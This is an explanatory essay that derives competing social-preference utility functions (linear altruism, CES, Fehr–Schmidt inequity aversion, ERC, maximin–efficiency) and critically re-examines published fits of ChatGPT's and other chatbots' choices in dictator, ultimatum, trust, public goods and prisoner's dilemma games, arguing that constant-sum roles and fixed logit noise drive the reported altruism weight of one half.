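# Altruism, inequity aversion or efficiency: which utility function fits the allocation choices of language models

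## The competing utility functions and how they differ

Economists use the term *social preferences* for the weight that people put on other people's payoffs. They study these preferences with small allocation games, usually played for real money, and summarise the results in a utility function, a formula that gives higher numbers to the divisions of money that the chooser likes better. Researchers have recently given the same games to large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, and fitted the same formulas to the answers.

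The utility functions assume different reasons for giving money away. A chooser might value the partner's payoff, dislike a gap between the two payoffs, or care about both the total and the payoff of whoever ends up with least. These motives often lead to the same choice, so it helps to know where their predictions differ before asking which function fits a language model. Most of these differences can be derived algebraically.

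### Three tasks, and what a fit claims

In the *dictator game*, one player, the dictator, receives a sum, say $100, and chooses how much to pass to a recipient, who starts with nothing and has no say. Someone who cared only about their own money would keep everything. Capraro, Halpern and Perc (2022) review the human evidence in *From outcome-based to language-based preferences* and report that many dictators give something, with choices clustered at zero and at half the sum.

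The *ultimatum game* adds a veto. A proposer offers a division of a sum, and a responder either accepts it or rejects it, in which case both receive nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive offer, and a proposer who foresaw this would offer the smallest sum possible. *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (Fehr and Schmidt, 1999) summarises earlier experiments that contradict both predictions. Most offers were between 40% and 50% of the sum, almost none were below 20%, and responders frequently rejected low offers. The responder's decision is cleaner evidence about preferences because it is a choice between the proposed division and (0, 0), while a proposer's offer depends on both generosity and a guess about what the responder will accept.

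In a *binary allocation choice*, the chooser picks one of two fixed pairs of payoffs. Each pair lists the chooser's payoff first, so (1, 5) means $1 for the chooser and $5 for the partner. The experimenter can use any two pairs, including pairs with different totals or pairs in which the partner gets more than the chooser whichever is picked.

To fit a utility function, a researcher takes a formula with one or two free numbers, called parameters, and searches for the values that make the chosen options score higher than the rejected ones. A good fit means that the choices look *as if* the chooser maximised the formula, but it does not show that a person or a program computes anything of the kind. In their survey *Preferences over Income Distributions*, Engelmann and Strobel (2007) note that about 98% of the subjects in a well-known set of dictator games by Andreoni and Miller made choices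 that some well-behaved utility function could produce, though the best-fitting functions differed substantially from one subject to the next.

All the formulas below assume that only the payoffs count, and this assumption can fail. In an experiment by List that Capraro and colleagues describe, the dictator had $10, the recipient had $5, and the dictator could hand over up to $5. About 70% gave something, with a peak at $2.50. List then added the option of taking $1 from the recipient. The peak moved to zero, although only 20% of dictators took the dollar. Adding an option that someone doesn't want shouldn't change whether they prefer giving $2.50 to giving nothing, so no function of the payoffs alone can reproduce both results. Capraro and colleagues collect similar findings on wording. For instance, responders reject more offers when the instructions use the phrase "rejecting the proposer's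 offer" than when they use "reducing the proposer's payoff". A utility function fitted to one version of a game may therefore reflect that version's options and wording as much as the chooser's preferences.

### Five formulas

Write x for the chooser's own payoff and y for the partner's. *Linear altruism* is a weighted average of the two:

U = b·x + (1 − b)·y

With b = 0.7, (100, 0) scores 70 and (50, 50) scores 50, so this chooser keeps the whole $100 despite putting a weight of 0.3 on the partner's payoff. Some economists write the same preferences as x + a·y. Dividing by 1 + a turns that into a weighted average, so a = 0.25 is equivalent to b = 0.8.

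A partner weight below zero means spite, and a spiteful chooser may reject offers in the ultimatum game. To turn down (2, 8) in favour of (0, 0), the chooser needs 2b + 8(1 − b) to be negative, which requires b above 4/3 and a partner weight below −1/3. The same chooser would never give a cent in a dictator game. Yet many people give as dictators and reject offers as responders, and no single value of b fits both choices. Capraro and colleagues recount a quantitative version of this objection from Levine, who estimates spite from the rejections and finds that, if proposers come from the same population, they should offer substantially more than they do.

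*CES utility* (for "constant elasticity of substitution") bends the weighted average:

U = (b·x^r + (1 − b)·y^r)^(1/r)

At r = 1, the formula reduces to linear altruism. As r falls, the chooser cares more about balance, and as r goes towards minus infinity, the utility approaches the smaller of the two payoffs. With b = 1/2 and r = 1/2, (50, 50) scores 50, (80, 20) scores 45 and (100, 0) scores 25, whereas linear altruism with b = 1/2 would score all three at 50.

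Andreoni and Miller fitted this function to the dictators whose choices matched no simple rule, and Capraro and colleagues report the three resulting groups: "weakly selfish" (b = 0.758, r = 0.621), "weakly Rawlsian", after the philosopher John Rawls and his concern for the worst-off (b = 0.654, r = −0.350), and "weakly utilitarian" (b = 0.576, r = 0.669). In a plain division of $100, the best choice satisfies x/y = (b/(1 − b))^(1/(1 − r)) whenever r is below 1. With these estimates, the weakly selfish dictator keeps about $95, the weakly utilitarian one $72 and the weakly Rawlsian one $62. The weakly Rawlsian dictator gives the most despite having the second-highest weight on own payoff, b, because the split also depends on r.

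The third candidate comes from Fehr and Schmidt, and it starts from gaps:

U = x − α·max(y − x, 0) − β·max(x − y, 0)

The chooser loses α for every dollar by which it is behind the partner and β for every dollar by which it is ahead. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, the pair (80, 20) scores 80 − 15 = 65, and (20, 80) scores 20 − 30 = −10. Fehr and Schmidt assume that being behind hurts at least as much as being ahead (β ≤ α) and that β lies between 0 and 1. At β = 0.5, a chooser who is ahead is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the partner. At β = 1, it would throw away a dollar to shrink its lead, which they find very implausible. They set no upper limit on α. A chooser with α = 4 gives up $1 whenever that takes $1.25 away from a richer partner, and they think bargaining experiments show that such people exist.

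Inequity aversion can explain why responders reject low offers. A responder offered s dollars out of $10, with s below 5, accepts if s − α(10 − 2s) is positive, where α measures how much the responder dislikes getting less than the proposer. For α = 0.5, the threshold is $2.50. *Distribution*, a chapter of an online textbook on behavioural economics, works through this example.

Bolton and Ockenfels (2000), in *ERC*, short for "equity, reciprocity, and competition", also assume that people care about relative standing. They measure it by the chooser's share of the total, s = x/(x + y), where Fehr and Schmidt use the gap in dollars. Their theory restricts the shape of the utility function and leaves the exact formula open: at a constant share more money is better, and at a constant own payoff an equal share is best. One simple member of the family is

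U = x − k·(s − 1/2)²

With k = 400, (100, 0) scores 0, (80, 20) scores 44 and (50, 50) scores 50. The best division of $100 is (62.50, 37.50), which scores 56.25. When there is nothing to divide, the share is one half by definition, so (0, 0) scores 0. The responder therefore rejects (1, 9), which scores −63.

Engelmann and Strobel remark that two-person games cannot separate ERC from Fehr–Schmidt except in rather artificial examples. An example of this kind is a move from (10, 20) to (20, 40), where the chooser gets the first amount. Every ERC chooser likes the move because it doubles both payoffs and leaves the shares unchanged, but a Fehr–Schmidt chooser with α above 1 dislikes it because it also doubles the gap.

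The last candidate, the *maximin–efficiency model*, comes from the appendix of Charness and Rabin (2002), *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests*. "Efficiency" in this literature means the sum of everyone's payoffs, and "maximin" means preferring the allocation whose worst-off person gets the most. Charness and Rabin mix the two into a standard of social good, and then mix that standard with the chooser's own payoff:

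U = (1 − λ)·x + λ·[δ·min(x, y) + (1 − δ)·(x + y)]

Here λ is the weight on the social good relative to self-interest, and δ is the weight on the worst-off person relative to the total. Both range from 0 to 1. With λ = 0.8 and δ = 0.5, (50, 50) scores 10 + 0.8·(25 + 50) = 70, (80, 20) scores 16 + 0.8·(10 + 50) = 64, and (100, 0) scores 60.

### Two partner weights

For two people, linear altruism, Fehr–Schmidt and the maximin–efficiency model are all special cases of one scheme. The chooser puts some weight on the partner's payoff and the rest on its own, and the weight may depend on whether the chooser is ahead or behind. Call the two partner weights w_ahead and w_behind (Charness and Rabin write ρ and σ). Then

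U = (1 − w_ahead)·x + w_ahead·y when the chooser is ahead,

U = (1 − w_behind)·x + w_behind·y when the chooser is behind.

Linear altruism has 1 − b in both places, so w_ahead = w_behind.

In the Fehr–Schmidt function, only the β term is active when the chooser is ahead, and x − β(x − y) rearranges to (1 − β)x + βy. The weight on the partner's payoff is therefore w_ahead = β, so the partner's gains raise the chooser's utility. When the chooser is behind, only the α term is active, and x − α(y − x) rearranges to (1 + α)x − αy. The weight is then w_behind = −α, so the partner's gains lower the chooser's utility.

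The maximin–efficiency model takes one more step. Ahead, the partner is the worst-off person, min(x, y) equals y, and collecting terms gives (1 − λδ)x + λy. Behind, min(x, y) equals x, and the terms collect to x + λ(1 − δ)y. In both lines the weights add up to 1 + λ(1 − δ). Dividing by that sum gives

w_ahead = λ / (1 + λ(1 − δ)) and w_behind = λ(1 − δ) / (1 + λ(1 − δ)).

Neither weight can be negative, and w_behind is (1 − δ) times w_ahead, so w_behind never exceeds w_ahead. The chooser with λ = 0.8 and δ = 0.5 has a w_ahead of about 0.57 and a w_behind of about 0.29. Setting δ = 0 removes the concern for the worst-off, makes the two weights equal and reduces the function to linear altruism with b of at least 1/2.

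Under the original limits (α at least as large as β), a Fehr–Schmidt chooser has w_behind at or below −w_ahead, while a maximin–efficiency chooser has w_behind at or above zero. These restrictions overlap only where both weights are zero and the chooser is purely selfish. Otherwise, the two functions differ in the sign of the partner weight when the chooser is behind. *Distribution* illustrates the difference with a choice between (0, 1) and (1, 5). Both people do better under (1, 5), and anyone with a non-negative w_behind takes it. A chooser with w_behind = −1/2 scores (0, 1) at −1/2 and (1, 5) at −1, and so gives up a dollar to keep the partner from gaining four.

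The two models are nonetheless more similar than their names suggest. For two people, the smaller payoff equals half the total minus half the gap. With payoffs of (80, 20), for example, half of 100 minus half of 60 is 20. Caring about the worse-off person therefore means wanting both a larger total and a smaller gap. Engelmann and Strobel argue more generally that two-person dictator games rarely separate the motives, because reducing one's own lead looks like maximin and reducing the partner's lead looks like competitiveness.

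Charness and Rabin add a third parameter for reciprocity, which lowers both weights when the partner has misbehaved. Without it, nobody with non-negative weights would reject a positive offer in the ultimatum game, because rejection makes both people poorer. In their account, people reject stingy offers as punishment. Fehr and Schmidt can explain rejections without this parameter, though they concede that a positive α may stand in for a reaction to bad intentions, and that their model does not explain why α is positive. A rejected offer alone does not show which explanation is correct.

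In CES and ERC, the value of a partner's dollar changes with the division, so two numbers cannot summarize either function. A CES chooser with b = 1/2 and r = 1/2 values a partner's dollar as much as its own at (50, 50) and twice as much at (80, 20). An ERC chooser places no value on a partner's dollar when shares are equal, and increasing value on it as the chooser's own share rises above one half.

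### What a $100 dictator game can show

Suppose the chooser keeps x and gives 100 − x. Ahead, with x above 50, substituting into the two-weight scheme gives

U = 100·w_ahead + (1 − 2·w_ahead)·x.

If w_ahead is below 1/2, utility rises with every dollar kept, so the chooser keeps all $100. If w_ahead is above 1/2, utility rises with every dollar given until both have the same amount. The same rule applies with w_behind once the chooser has less than the other, so if w_behind is below 1/2, the chooser stops giving at the even split. An even split is a best choice exactly when w_ahead is at least 1/2 and w_behind is at most 1/2.

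| Model | w_ahead | w_behind | (50, 50) is a best choice when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear altruism | 1 − b | 1 − b | b = 1/2, where every split ties |
| Fehr–Schmidt | β | −α | β ≥ 1/2 |
| Maximin–efficiency | λ / (1 + λ(1 − δ)) | λ(1 − δ) / (1 + λ(1 − δ)) | λ ≥ 1/(1 + δ) |
| CES with r below 1 | varies with the division | varies with the division | b = 1/2 |
| ERC | varies with the division | varies with the division | own money carries no weight |

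The condition for the maximin–efficiency model comes from setting its w_ahead to at least 1/2 and solving for λ; its w_behind never exceeds 1/2. A chooser who cares only about the worst-off person and itself (δ = 1) splits evenly when λ is at least 1/2. One who cares only about the total and itself (δ = 0) never strictly prefers an even split and is indifferent only at λ = 1.

Fehr–Schmidt and the maximin–efficiency model both predict an even split over a wide range of parameters, so a chooser who always divides $100 equally gives no evidence for one over the other. Linear altruism allows an even split only at b = 1/2, the value found in an early fit to ChatGPT's choices. At that value, (100, 0), (50, 50), (0, 100) and every other split of the $100 score 50, so the model gives no reason to choose the even one.

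ERC has the opposite difficulty. It predicts that the dictator will always keep a little more than half, because its penalty for inequality is flat at the equal share, so keeping the first dollar beyond $50 barely raises the penalty but still brings in a full dollar. Engelmann and Strobel point out that Bolton and Ockenfels try to avoid this by letting the utility of money be only weakly increasing, which contradicts their own assumption that people strictly prefer more money at a given share. The problem depends on how finely the money can be divided, so a test with coarse options can miss it. If the dictator can give only multiples of $10, the main alternative to (50, 50) is (60, 40), and in the example formula the dictator prefers (50, 50) once k exceeds 1,000. With $1 steps, k has to exceed 10,000.

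Fehr and Schmidt's linear utility function does not explain gifts between nothing and half well. It predicts that a chooser either keeps everything or splits evenly, and a gift of $30 is a best choice only if w_ahead is exactly 1/2. In an experiment by Forsythe and colleagues that Fehr and Schmidt cite, however, about 60% of dictators gave something less than half. Fehr and Schmidt acknowledge that the data refute the prediction. They propose letting the dislike of being ahead grow more than proportionally with the lead, which allows intermediate gifts but adds a parameter. CES and ERC produce such gifts without modification.

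Under the original Fehr–Schmidt limits, a dictator who splits evenly must have a β of at least 1/2, and since α may not be smaller than β, α must also be at least 1/2. The acceptance threshold in the ultimatum game is α/(1 + 2α) of the sum, which is a quarter at α = 1/2 and rises with α. A chooser who splits evenly as a dictator should therefore reject any offer below 25% as a responder, while a maximin–efficiency chooser without reciprocity should accept it. This prediction depends on α being at least as large as β, but Engelmann and Strobel report that 38% of subjects in an experiment by Blanco, Engelmann and Normann had a β larger than their α.

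### Noisy choice and identification

Real choosers are inconsistent. A person offered the same pair of options twice may answer differently, and so may a language model sampled twice on the same prompt. Read strictly, a utility function forbids this except at ties, and a single stray answer would refute it. Researchers therefore add a model of noise, most often the *logit choice rule*: options with higher utility are chosen more often, but not always. For two options A and B, the probability of choosing A is

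P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(U_A − U_B)/t)),

where t measures the noise. Take a Fehr–Schmidt chooser with β = 0.6 who decides between (50, 50), which scores 50, and (100, 0), which scores 40. With t = 2 it picks the even split 99% of the time, with t = 10 about 73%, and with t = 100 barely more than half the time. Multiplying all the utilities by ten and t by ten as well changes none of these figures, so choices alone cannot reveal the overall scale of utility. Making the own and partner weights add up to one is a way of fixing it.

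Under linear altruism with b = 1/2, all 101 whole-dollar splits of $100 have the same utility, so the logit rule gives each a probability of just under 1%, whatever the value of t. A chooser who picks (50, 50) in all 100 runs is about as far from that prediction as possible. But the average gift is $50 in both cases, so a researcher who compared only average gifts would miss the difference.

*Identification* means that one utility function or parameter value can, at least in principle, be distinguished from another using the data. Without it, more data of the same kind does not help. For example, a thousand even splits of $100 are as compatible with w_ahead = 0.6 as with w_ahead = 0.9, and they are compatible with any w_behind of 1/2 or less.

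Some utility functions have parameters that no two-person game can identify. One example is Fehr–Schmidt with an extra term, g·(x + y), that represents a taste for efficiency. *Inequalities between Others Do Matter* (2016), a paper on dictator games with several recipients, cites a result by Engelmann that this three-parameter model is not identified. The reason is that the three parameters determine only two partner weights, w_ahead = (β + g)/(1 + 2g) and w_behind = (g − α)/(1 + 2g). A chooser with g = 0.5, α = 0.3 and β = 0.3 has partner weights of 0.4 and 0.1, and so does a chooser with g = 2, α = 1.5 and β = 0. The first mildly dislikes gaps in both directions, while the second strongly dislikes being behind and does not mind being ahead, yet they rank every pair of payoffs identically. The added term also makes w_behind positive when g is larger than α, which plain Fehr–Schmidt does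 not allow, so a researcher could describe the same choices as inequity aversion with a taste for efficiency or as the maximin–efficiency model.

More often, the problem is the choice of games. Charness and Rabin criticized the experiments that had inspired inequity aversion because, in many of them, subjects could depart from self-interest only by reducing inequality, so a model of inequality reduction was bound to fit well. Precise parameter estimates do not solve this problem. *Inequalities between Others Do Matter* describes a computer search for the set of games that would measure one chosen model's parameters with the least error, and distinguishes this aim from finding games that discriminate between rival models. Games chosen for precision may give tight estimates of α and β even when a different formula explains the chooser's answers equally well.

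## ChatGPT's choices fitted with a weighted average of payoffs

The best-known fit to a language model's choices uses the simplest of the formulas, linear altruism. In *A Turing test of whether AI chatbots are behaviorally similar to humans*, Mei, Xie and colleagues (2024) had two versions of ChatGPT play a set of classic games. They estimated that the chatbots act "as if they are maximizing an average of their own and partner's payoffs", with both payoffs weighted equally (b = 0.5). The estimate for the human players in their data was b = 0.6. A University of Michigan press release by Wadley included the suggestion that knowing ChatGPT is more altruistic than the average human could increase trust in it for negotiation, dispute resolution and caregiving.

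The numbers below come from the preprint, *A Turing Test* (Mei, Xie and colleagues, 2023), which the team revised on 1 January 2024. The journal accepted the paper three days later, according to Losey, a lawyer who writes about AI. The claim about payoffs is worded identically in both abstracts.

### The games and the players

Mei and colleagues tested March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in six games, running 30 separate sessions for each role. The models got the same instructions as human players but no money, so their choices were hypothetical. The team compared these choices with those of 88,595 people, mostly college and high-school students, who had played the games between 2015 and 2023 on MobLab, a platform for classroom experiments.

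Two of the games were the dictator and ultimatum games, each over $100. In the *trust game*, an investor with $100 passes any part of it to a banker, who receives triple that amount and decides how much to send back. In the *public goods game*, four players with $20 each choose how much to put into a common pot, and every player then receives an amount equal to half the pot. In the *prisoner's dilemma*, two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. They get $400 each if both cooperate and $300 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $700 and the other player gets nothing. The sixth game, a gamble, is not part of the fit because it involves no partner. The other five games have seven roles in total, because the ultimatum and trust games have two each.

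GPT-4 gave away exactly $50 in every dictator session and offered exactly $50 in every session as ultimatum proposer. As dictator, GPT-3.5 gave between $20 and $80, most often $30, with an average of $35. GPT-4 was more generous than the human dictators, who kept $74.14 on average. A utility function is meant to go further by explaining this generosity and predicting GPT-4's choices in games it has not yet played.

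### How the weight was fitted

The fit takes one role and one value of b at a time. For every action open to the player, Mei and colleagues compute the expected own payoff and the expected partner payoff against a partner drawn at random from the human data. The formula b·x + (1 − b)·y turns the two into a utility, and the action with the highest utility sets the standard. The error of a choice is the share of that best utility which the choice misses, squared:

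error = (1 − U(chosen) / U(best))²

The team averages the errors over all plays, repeats the calculation for other values of b, and picks the value with the lowest average.

They report that the error is lowest at b = 0.5 for both chatbots and at b = 0.6 for humans. In the averages printed on their chart, GPT-4 has an error of 0.03 at both values and GPT-3.5 has 0.05 at both, while humans have 0.05 at 0.5 and 0.04 at 0.6. The finding that the chatbots weigh the payoffs evenly while humans lean towards self-interest therefore depends on the third decimal place of the chatbots' errors.

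This is partly because the error measures lost utility rather than wrong predictions. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating costs the player $300 and brings the partner $400, whatever the partner does. A linear altruist cooperates if 400·(1 − b) exceeds 300·b, which holds for b below 4/7, or about 0.57. At b = 0.6, the formula always predicts defection, which is wrong for the 92% of first rounds in which GPT-4 cooperated. Yet GPT-4's error at 0.6 is only about 0.003, because cooperating at that weight falls less than 6% short of the best attainable utility, and the error squares that shortfall.

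### Games in which an even weight cannot fail

The dictator game is a *constant-sum game*, meaning the two players' payoffs add up to the same total whatever the dictator chooses. Linear altruism with b = 0.5 gives every division of that total the same utility, so every choice is a best choice.

The method assigns b = 0.5 to both a dictator who keeps $50 and one who keeps $74, although the second is more selfish. At b = 0.5, both have a utility of 50 and an error of zero. At b = 0.6, the best choice is to keep everything, which gives a utility of 60. The dictator who keeps $50 then has a utility of 50, a sixth below the best, and an error of 0.028. The one who keeps $74 has a utility of 44.4 + 10.4 = 54.8 and an error of 0.0075.

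Nearly any dictator would get an estimate of b = 0.5, even one who gave away only a dollar each time. When b is above 0.5 and the dictator gives away g dollars, the missed share of utility is (2b − 1)·g / (100b), which is positive for any gift and falls to zero only at b = 0.5. Accordingly, the preprint's chart for the dictator game shows an error of 0.00 at b = 0.5 for both humans and GPT-4. The exception on the selfish side is a dictator who always keeps all $100, for whom every value from 0.5 to 1 fits equally well.

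The banker in the trust game also divides a fixed total. Mei and colleagues assume an investment of $50, which triples to $150. With the $50 that the investor held back, the two players share $200 however much the banker returns. Human bankers end up with $90.79 on average, GPT-4 with $60.83 and GPT-3.5 with $37.50. Despite these large differences in generosity, all three have an error of 0.00 at b = 0.5.

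The public goods game belongs with them because the partner payoff in the preprint is that of only one other player. Each dollar contributed becomes two, which are split equally among the four players. The group's total rises, but the contributor loses 50 cents and each other player gains 50 cents, so the sum of the contributor's payoff and one partner's payoff stays the same. In the preprint's table of average payoffs, humans have $9.04 for themselves and $9.04 for a partner, and GPT-4 has $8.39 and $9.69, which makes $18.08 in both cases. GPT-3.5 contributes more than either, and its sum is $18.07, with the one-cent difference due to rounding. If the partner payoff had included all three other players, contributing a dollar would have cost 50 cents and brought the others $1.50, and the game would have tested whether the chatbots value the total.

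### What the remaining roles show

So in three of the seven roles, b = 0.5 gives no error no matter what the player does, and every other value gives some error. These roles pull the average towards 0.5 for any player who shares at all. The table lists the rounded errors from the preprint's charts, starting with these three roles and ending with the sums with and without them.

| Role | GPT-4 at 0.5 | GPT-4 at 0.6 | GPT-3.5 at 0.5 | GPT-3.5 at 0.6 | Humans at 0.5 | Humans at 0.6 |
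|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Trust banker | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Public goods | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Ultimatum proposer | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Ultimatum responder | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Trust investor | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
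| Sum, all seven | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Sum without dictator and banker | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Sum without public goods either | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.55 | 0.47 |

Without the dictator and the banker, GPT-4's errors add up to 0.25 at both b = 0.5 and b = 0.6. GPT-3.5's errors are now smaller at 0.6, the human value. Rounding can shift a sum of five such figures by up to 0.025, so GPT-4's tie is approximate, and at the extreme GPT-3.5's gap could vanish. The published averages are also taken over plays, so some games count more than others. Still, these roles give no evidence that an even weight fits better than the human one. GPT-4's better overall fit at 0.5 comes entirely from the dictator and banker roles, where 0.5 was bound to fit at least as well as 0.6.

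The remaining roles are not strong evidence for any weight. An ultimatum proposer who wants only money has good reason to offer half, because human responders often reject smaller offers. About 92% of them accept $50, so GPT-4's expected payoff is $45.98. The fitted error for GPT-4 as proposer is 0.00 at every weight from 0.6 to 1, so the even offer fits a purely selfish player as well as a fairly altruistic one.

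For the responder, the best fit is b = 1, complete selfishness, for both the chatbots and the humans. This is odd, because a selfish responder accepts any offer, while GPT-4's lowest acceptable offers clustered at $1 and $50, and a responder who holds out for $50 turns down a lot of money. The result arises because the fit did not allow b to exceed 1. If the responder rejects the pair (20, 80), the responder loses $20 and the proposer loses $80, so the loss of utility is 20 at b = 1 and 50 at b = 0.5. Only a spiteful responder, with b above 1, would reject the offer, and within the permitted range b = 1 fits best because it gives the smallest loss from rejecting.

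The trust investor is the only role in which an even weight (b = 0.5) makes a sharp prediction for the whole range of choices. Each dollar invested adds two dollars to the total, whether or not the banker returns anything, so a player who maximised the total would invest all $100 and bring it to $300. GPT-4 usually invested $50 and apparently never more, and the total averaged $192, more than a third below that maximum. No other weight brings GPT-4's error in this role below 0.13.

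In the remaining game, the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4's frequent cooperation does point to a b below 4/7 if linear altruism is the right formula. But the game lasted five rounds, and a selfish player may cooperate at first to keep the partner cooperating. Also, when the partner defected in the first round, every GPT-4 session that had cooperated defected in the second. The amount GPT-4 gave up by cooperating and the amount the partner gained were the same in both rounds, so a fixed weight on the partner's payoff doesn't explain the switch. Reciprocity would explain it, as would an attempt to teach the partner a lesson, and many sessions did return to cooperation in the third round.

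### The logit estimates

Mei and colleagues also estimate b separately for each game with the logit choice rule, and describe the results as similar. In their version, the probability of each action is proportional to e^U, where U is utility in dollars.

| Role | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator | 0.500 | 0.509 | 0.517 |
| Trust banker | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.504 |
| Public goods | 0.491 | 0.468 | 0.526 |
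| Ultimatum proposer | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Ultimatum responder | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Trust investor | 0.532 | 0.535 | 0.535 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.568 | 0.570 | 0.572 |

The chatbots' estimates are within a few hundredths of 0.5 in the three constant-sum roles, but so are the human estimates. In the two ultimatum roles, the estimates for all players are at the upper limit of the permitted range. In the last two roles, GPT-4's estimates differ from the human ones by 0.003 and 0.004.

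In the dictator game, the average amount kept fully determines the estimate of b. Each extra dollar kept adds 2b − 1 to the dictator's utility and so multiplies the probability of the choice by e^(2b − 1). At b = 0.517, that factor is about 1.035, so keeping $60 is 3.5% more likely than keeping $59, and so on up to $100. The average of this distribution is about $74, which matches what humans kept. At b = 0.509, the average is about $64, close to what GPT-3.5 kept. At b = 0.5, it is $50.

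Whatever changes the average gift changes b, so a fitted b describes a model under a particular prompt. When GPT-3.5 was asked to explain its choice, its average gift rose from $35 to $46, which lowers b from 0.509 to about 0.502. GPT-4 kept to the even split with or without an explanation, in front of a witness, and in the role of a mathematician or a fund manager. Longer instructions can be written to produce other gifts. *AI Behavioral Science*, a later set of slides by the same team (Mei, Xie and colleagues), quotes three descriptions of a character, for dictators who share 30%, 50% and 70% of the money.

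The logit model with b = 0.5 describes GPT-4's individual choices badly, because it makes every split equally likely. GPT-4 chose $50 all thirty times, which a player following the model would do with a probability of about one in 10^60. The standard error of 0.003 on GPT-4's estimate does not reflect this poor fit, because it is calculated from the spread the model predicts, not the spread in the data, which was zero. A dictator who picked amounts at random and averaged $50 would get the same estimate and standard error.

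The scale of the estimates is also arbitrary. The formula in the preprint omits the noise parameter, t, which amounts to setting it to 1 when payoffs are in dollars. Recording the same dictator choices in cents would have given a human estimate of about 0.5002. The estimates in the constant-sum roles are therefore close to 0.5 partly because of the units used.

The fixed noise level has a similar effect in the prisoner's dilemma. The model is almost deterministic on either side of the cut-off at 4/7, since shifting b by 0.01 changes the utility difference by 7 and the odds by a factor of about 1,100. Moving b from 0.572 to 0.568 is enough to raise the cooperation rate from the human 45% to GPT-4's 92%. The estimates still put the players in the right order, and Mei and colleagues are correct that several of the chatbots' values are significantly lower than the human ones. But those differences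 only reflect who gave or cooperated more, which the raw choices show without a model.

### What the CES version repairs

Mei and colleagues acknowledge the central weakness of the weighted average, which is that with b = 0.5, "how a total payoff is allocated is inconsequential". They therefore repeat the analysis with CES utility and set r, the parameter that governs the preference for balanced payoffs, to 1/2.

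In the dictator game, this removes the tie. At b = 0.5, the error is now 0 for an even split, 0.004 for keeping $74 and 0.25 for keeping everything. A dictator who always keeps $74 has a best weight of about 0.63, which differs from that of one who always splits evenly. For the human players as a group, the error is 0.08 at b = 0.5 and is lowest, at 0.02, when b = 0.7. Their best weight is higher than that of someone who always keeps the average amount because many of them keep everything, and those choices produce the largest errors when b is low.

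GPT-4's best weight is exactly 0.5, but its error rounds to 0.00 at 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, so the error measure is not sensitive enough to establish that value firmly. For example, at b = 0.6 the best choice would be to keep about $69, but an even splitter still obtains 96% of the best utility. In the roles other than dictator and banker, GPT-4's CES errors add up to 0.24 at both 0.5 and 0.6, so they don't separate these two weights either. For humans, the average error over all games has its lowest printed value at 0.6 under both formulas.

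The logit estimates differ more clearly between players with CES utility. In the dictator game they are 0.500 for GPT-4, 0.582 for GPT-3.5 and 0.658 for humans. The logit model can now favour even splits, but because its noise level is fixed, it predicts exactly $50 only about 4% of the time and spreads the other choices within about $10 on either side. An estimated noise parameter would have shrunk towards zero and let the logit model fit GPT-4's unvarying choice.

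Another limitation is that the team chose r instead of estimating it. In a dictator game, different combinations of b and r can fit the same choices. For someone who always keeps $74, the best-fitting b is 0.63 if r is 1/2, 0.74 if r is close to zero, and 0.89 if r is −1. For someone who always splits evenly, b is 0.5 at every value of r below 1, so the choices don't narrow down r. This person might care almost only about the total and use balance as a tie-breaker (r just under 1), or almost only about the smaller payoff (r far below zero). CES utility explains why GPT-4 prefers $50 to $74, but the dictator game cannot show which of these two preferences it resembles. The words "fair", "equal" and "equally" stood out in GPT-4's written answers. They fit a taste for balance better than a taste for large totals, though a model's stated reason is weak evidence for the rule its choices follow.

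### Five model families

In December 2024, most of the same team extended the exercise to models from companies other than OpenAI in *How Different AI Chatbots Behave?* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2024). They collected 50 valid answers per role from 17 models and reported mainly on five flagships of that year: GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral Large 2. They took the prompts, the human data and the fitting method from the earlier paper.

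Most of the flagship models split the money evenly as dictators and as ultimatum proposers, and the linear fit again gave weights near one half. Xie and colleagues conclude that the chatbots' errors are consistently lowest at b = 0.5, under both linear and CES utility, and that the chatbots place more emphasis on fairness than humans do. The printed numbers don't fully support the first conclusion. Under linear altruism, the average errors of Llama, Gemini and Claude are the same to two decimals at b = 0.5 and b = 0.6, and under CES, Llama's error is lowest at b = 0.6. The second conclusion does not follow from the linear fit, because a linear altruist with b = 0.5 is indifferent to how a fixed total is divided.

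Here too, the result depends on the constant-sum roles. The ultimatum responder must be excluded from the comparison because the chart of linear errors for that role repeats the proposer's numbers. In the three other roles where the total can change (ultimatum proposer, trust investor and prisoner's dilemma), none of the five models fits an even weight of 0.5 better than the human weight of 0.6. The summed errors at 0.5 and 0.6 are 0.12 and 0.12 for Llama, 0.13 and 0.13 for Mistral, 0.17 and 0.16 for GPT-4o, 0.29 and 0.27 for Gemini, and 0.26 and 0.22 for Claude. As trust investors, the models mostly put in about $50, as GPT-4 had, so the total was $100 less than the one that maximizes utility at an even weight.

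In the follow-up, Xie and colleagues also test whether a model shows the same preferences in different games, by measuring the average distance between its error curves. Under linear altruism, Mistral Large 2 is the most consistent flagship at 0.108 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the least at 0.143, with humans at 0.114. However, the curves also depend on the games. At b = 0, where only the partner's payoff counts, a player who is selfish in every game has an error of 1 as dictator, since the partner gets nothing. The same player's error in the public goods game is about 0.47, since the partner still gains from what the others contribute. A perfectly consistent player would therefore appear inconsistent, and small differences between models are hard to interpret.

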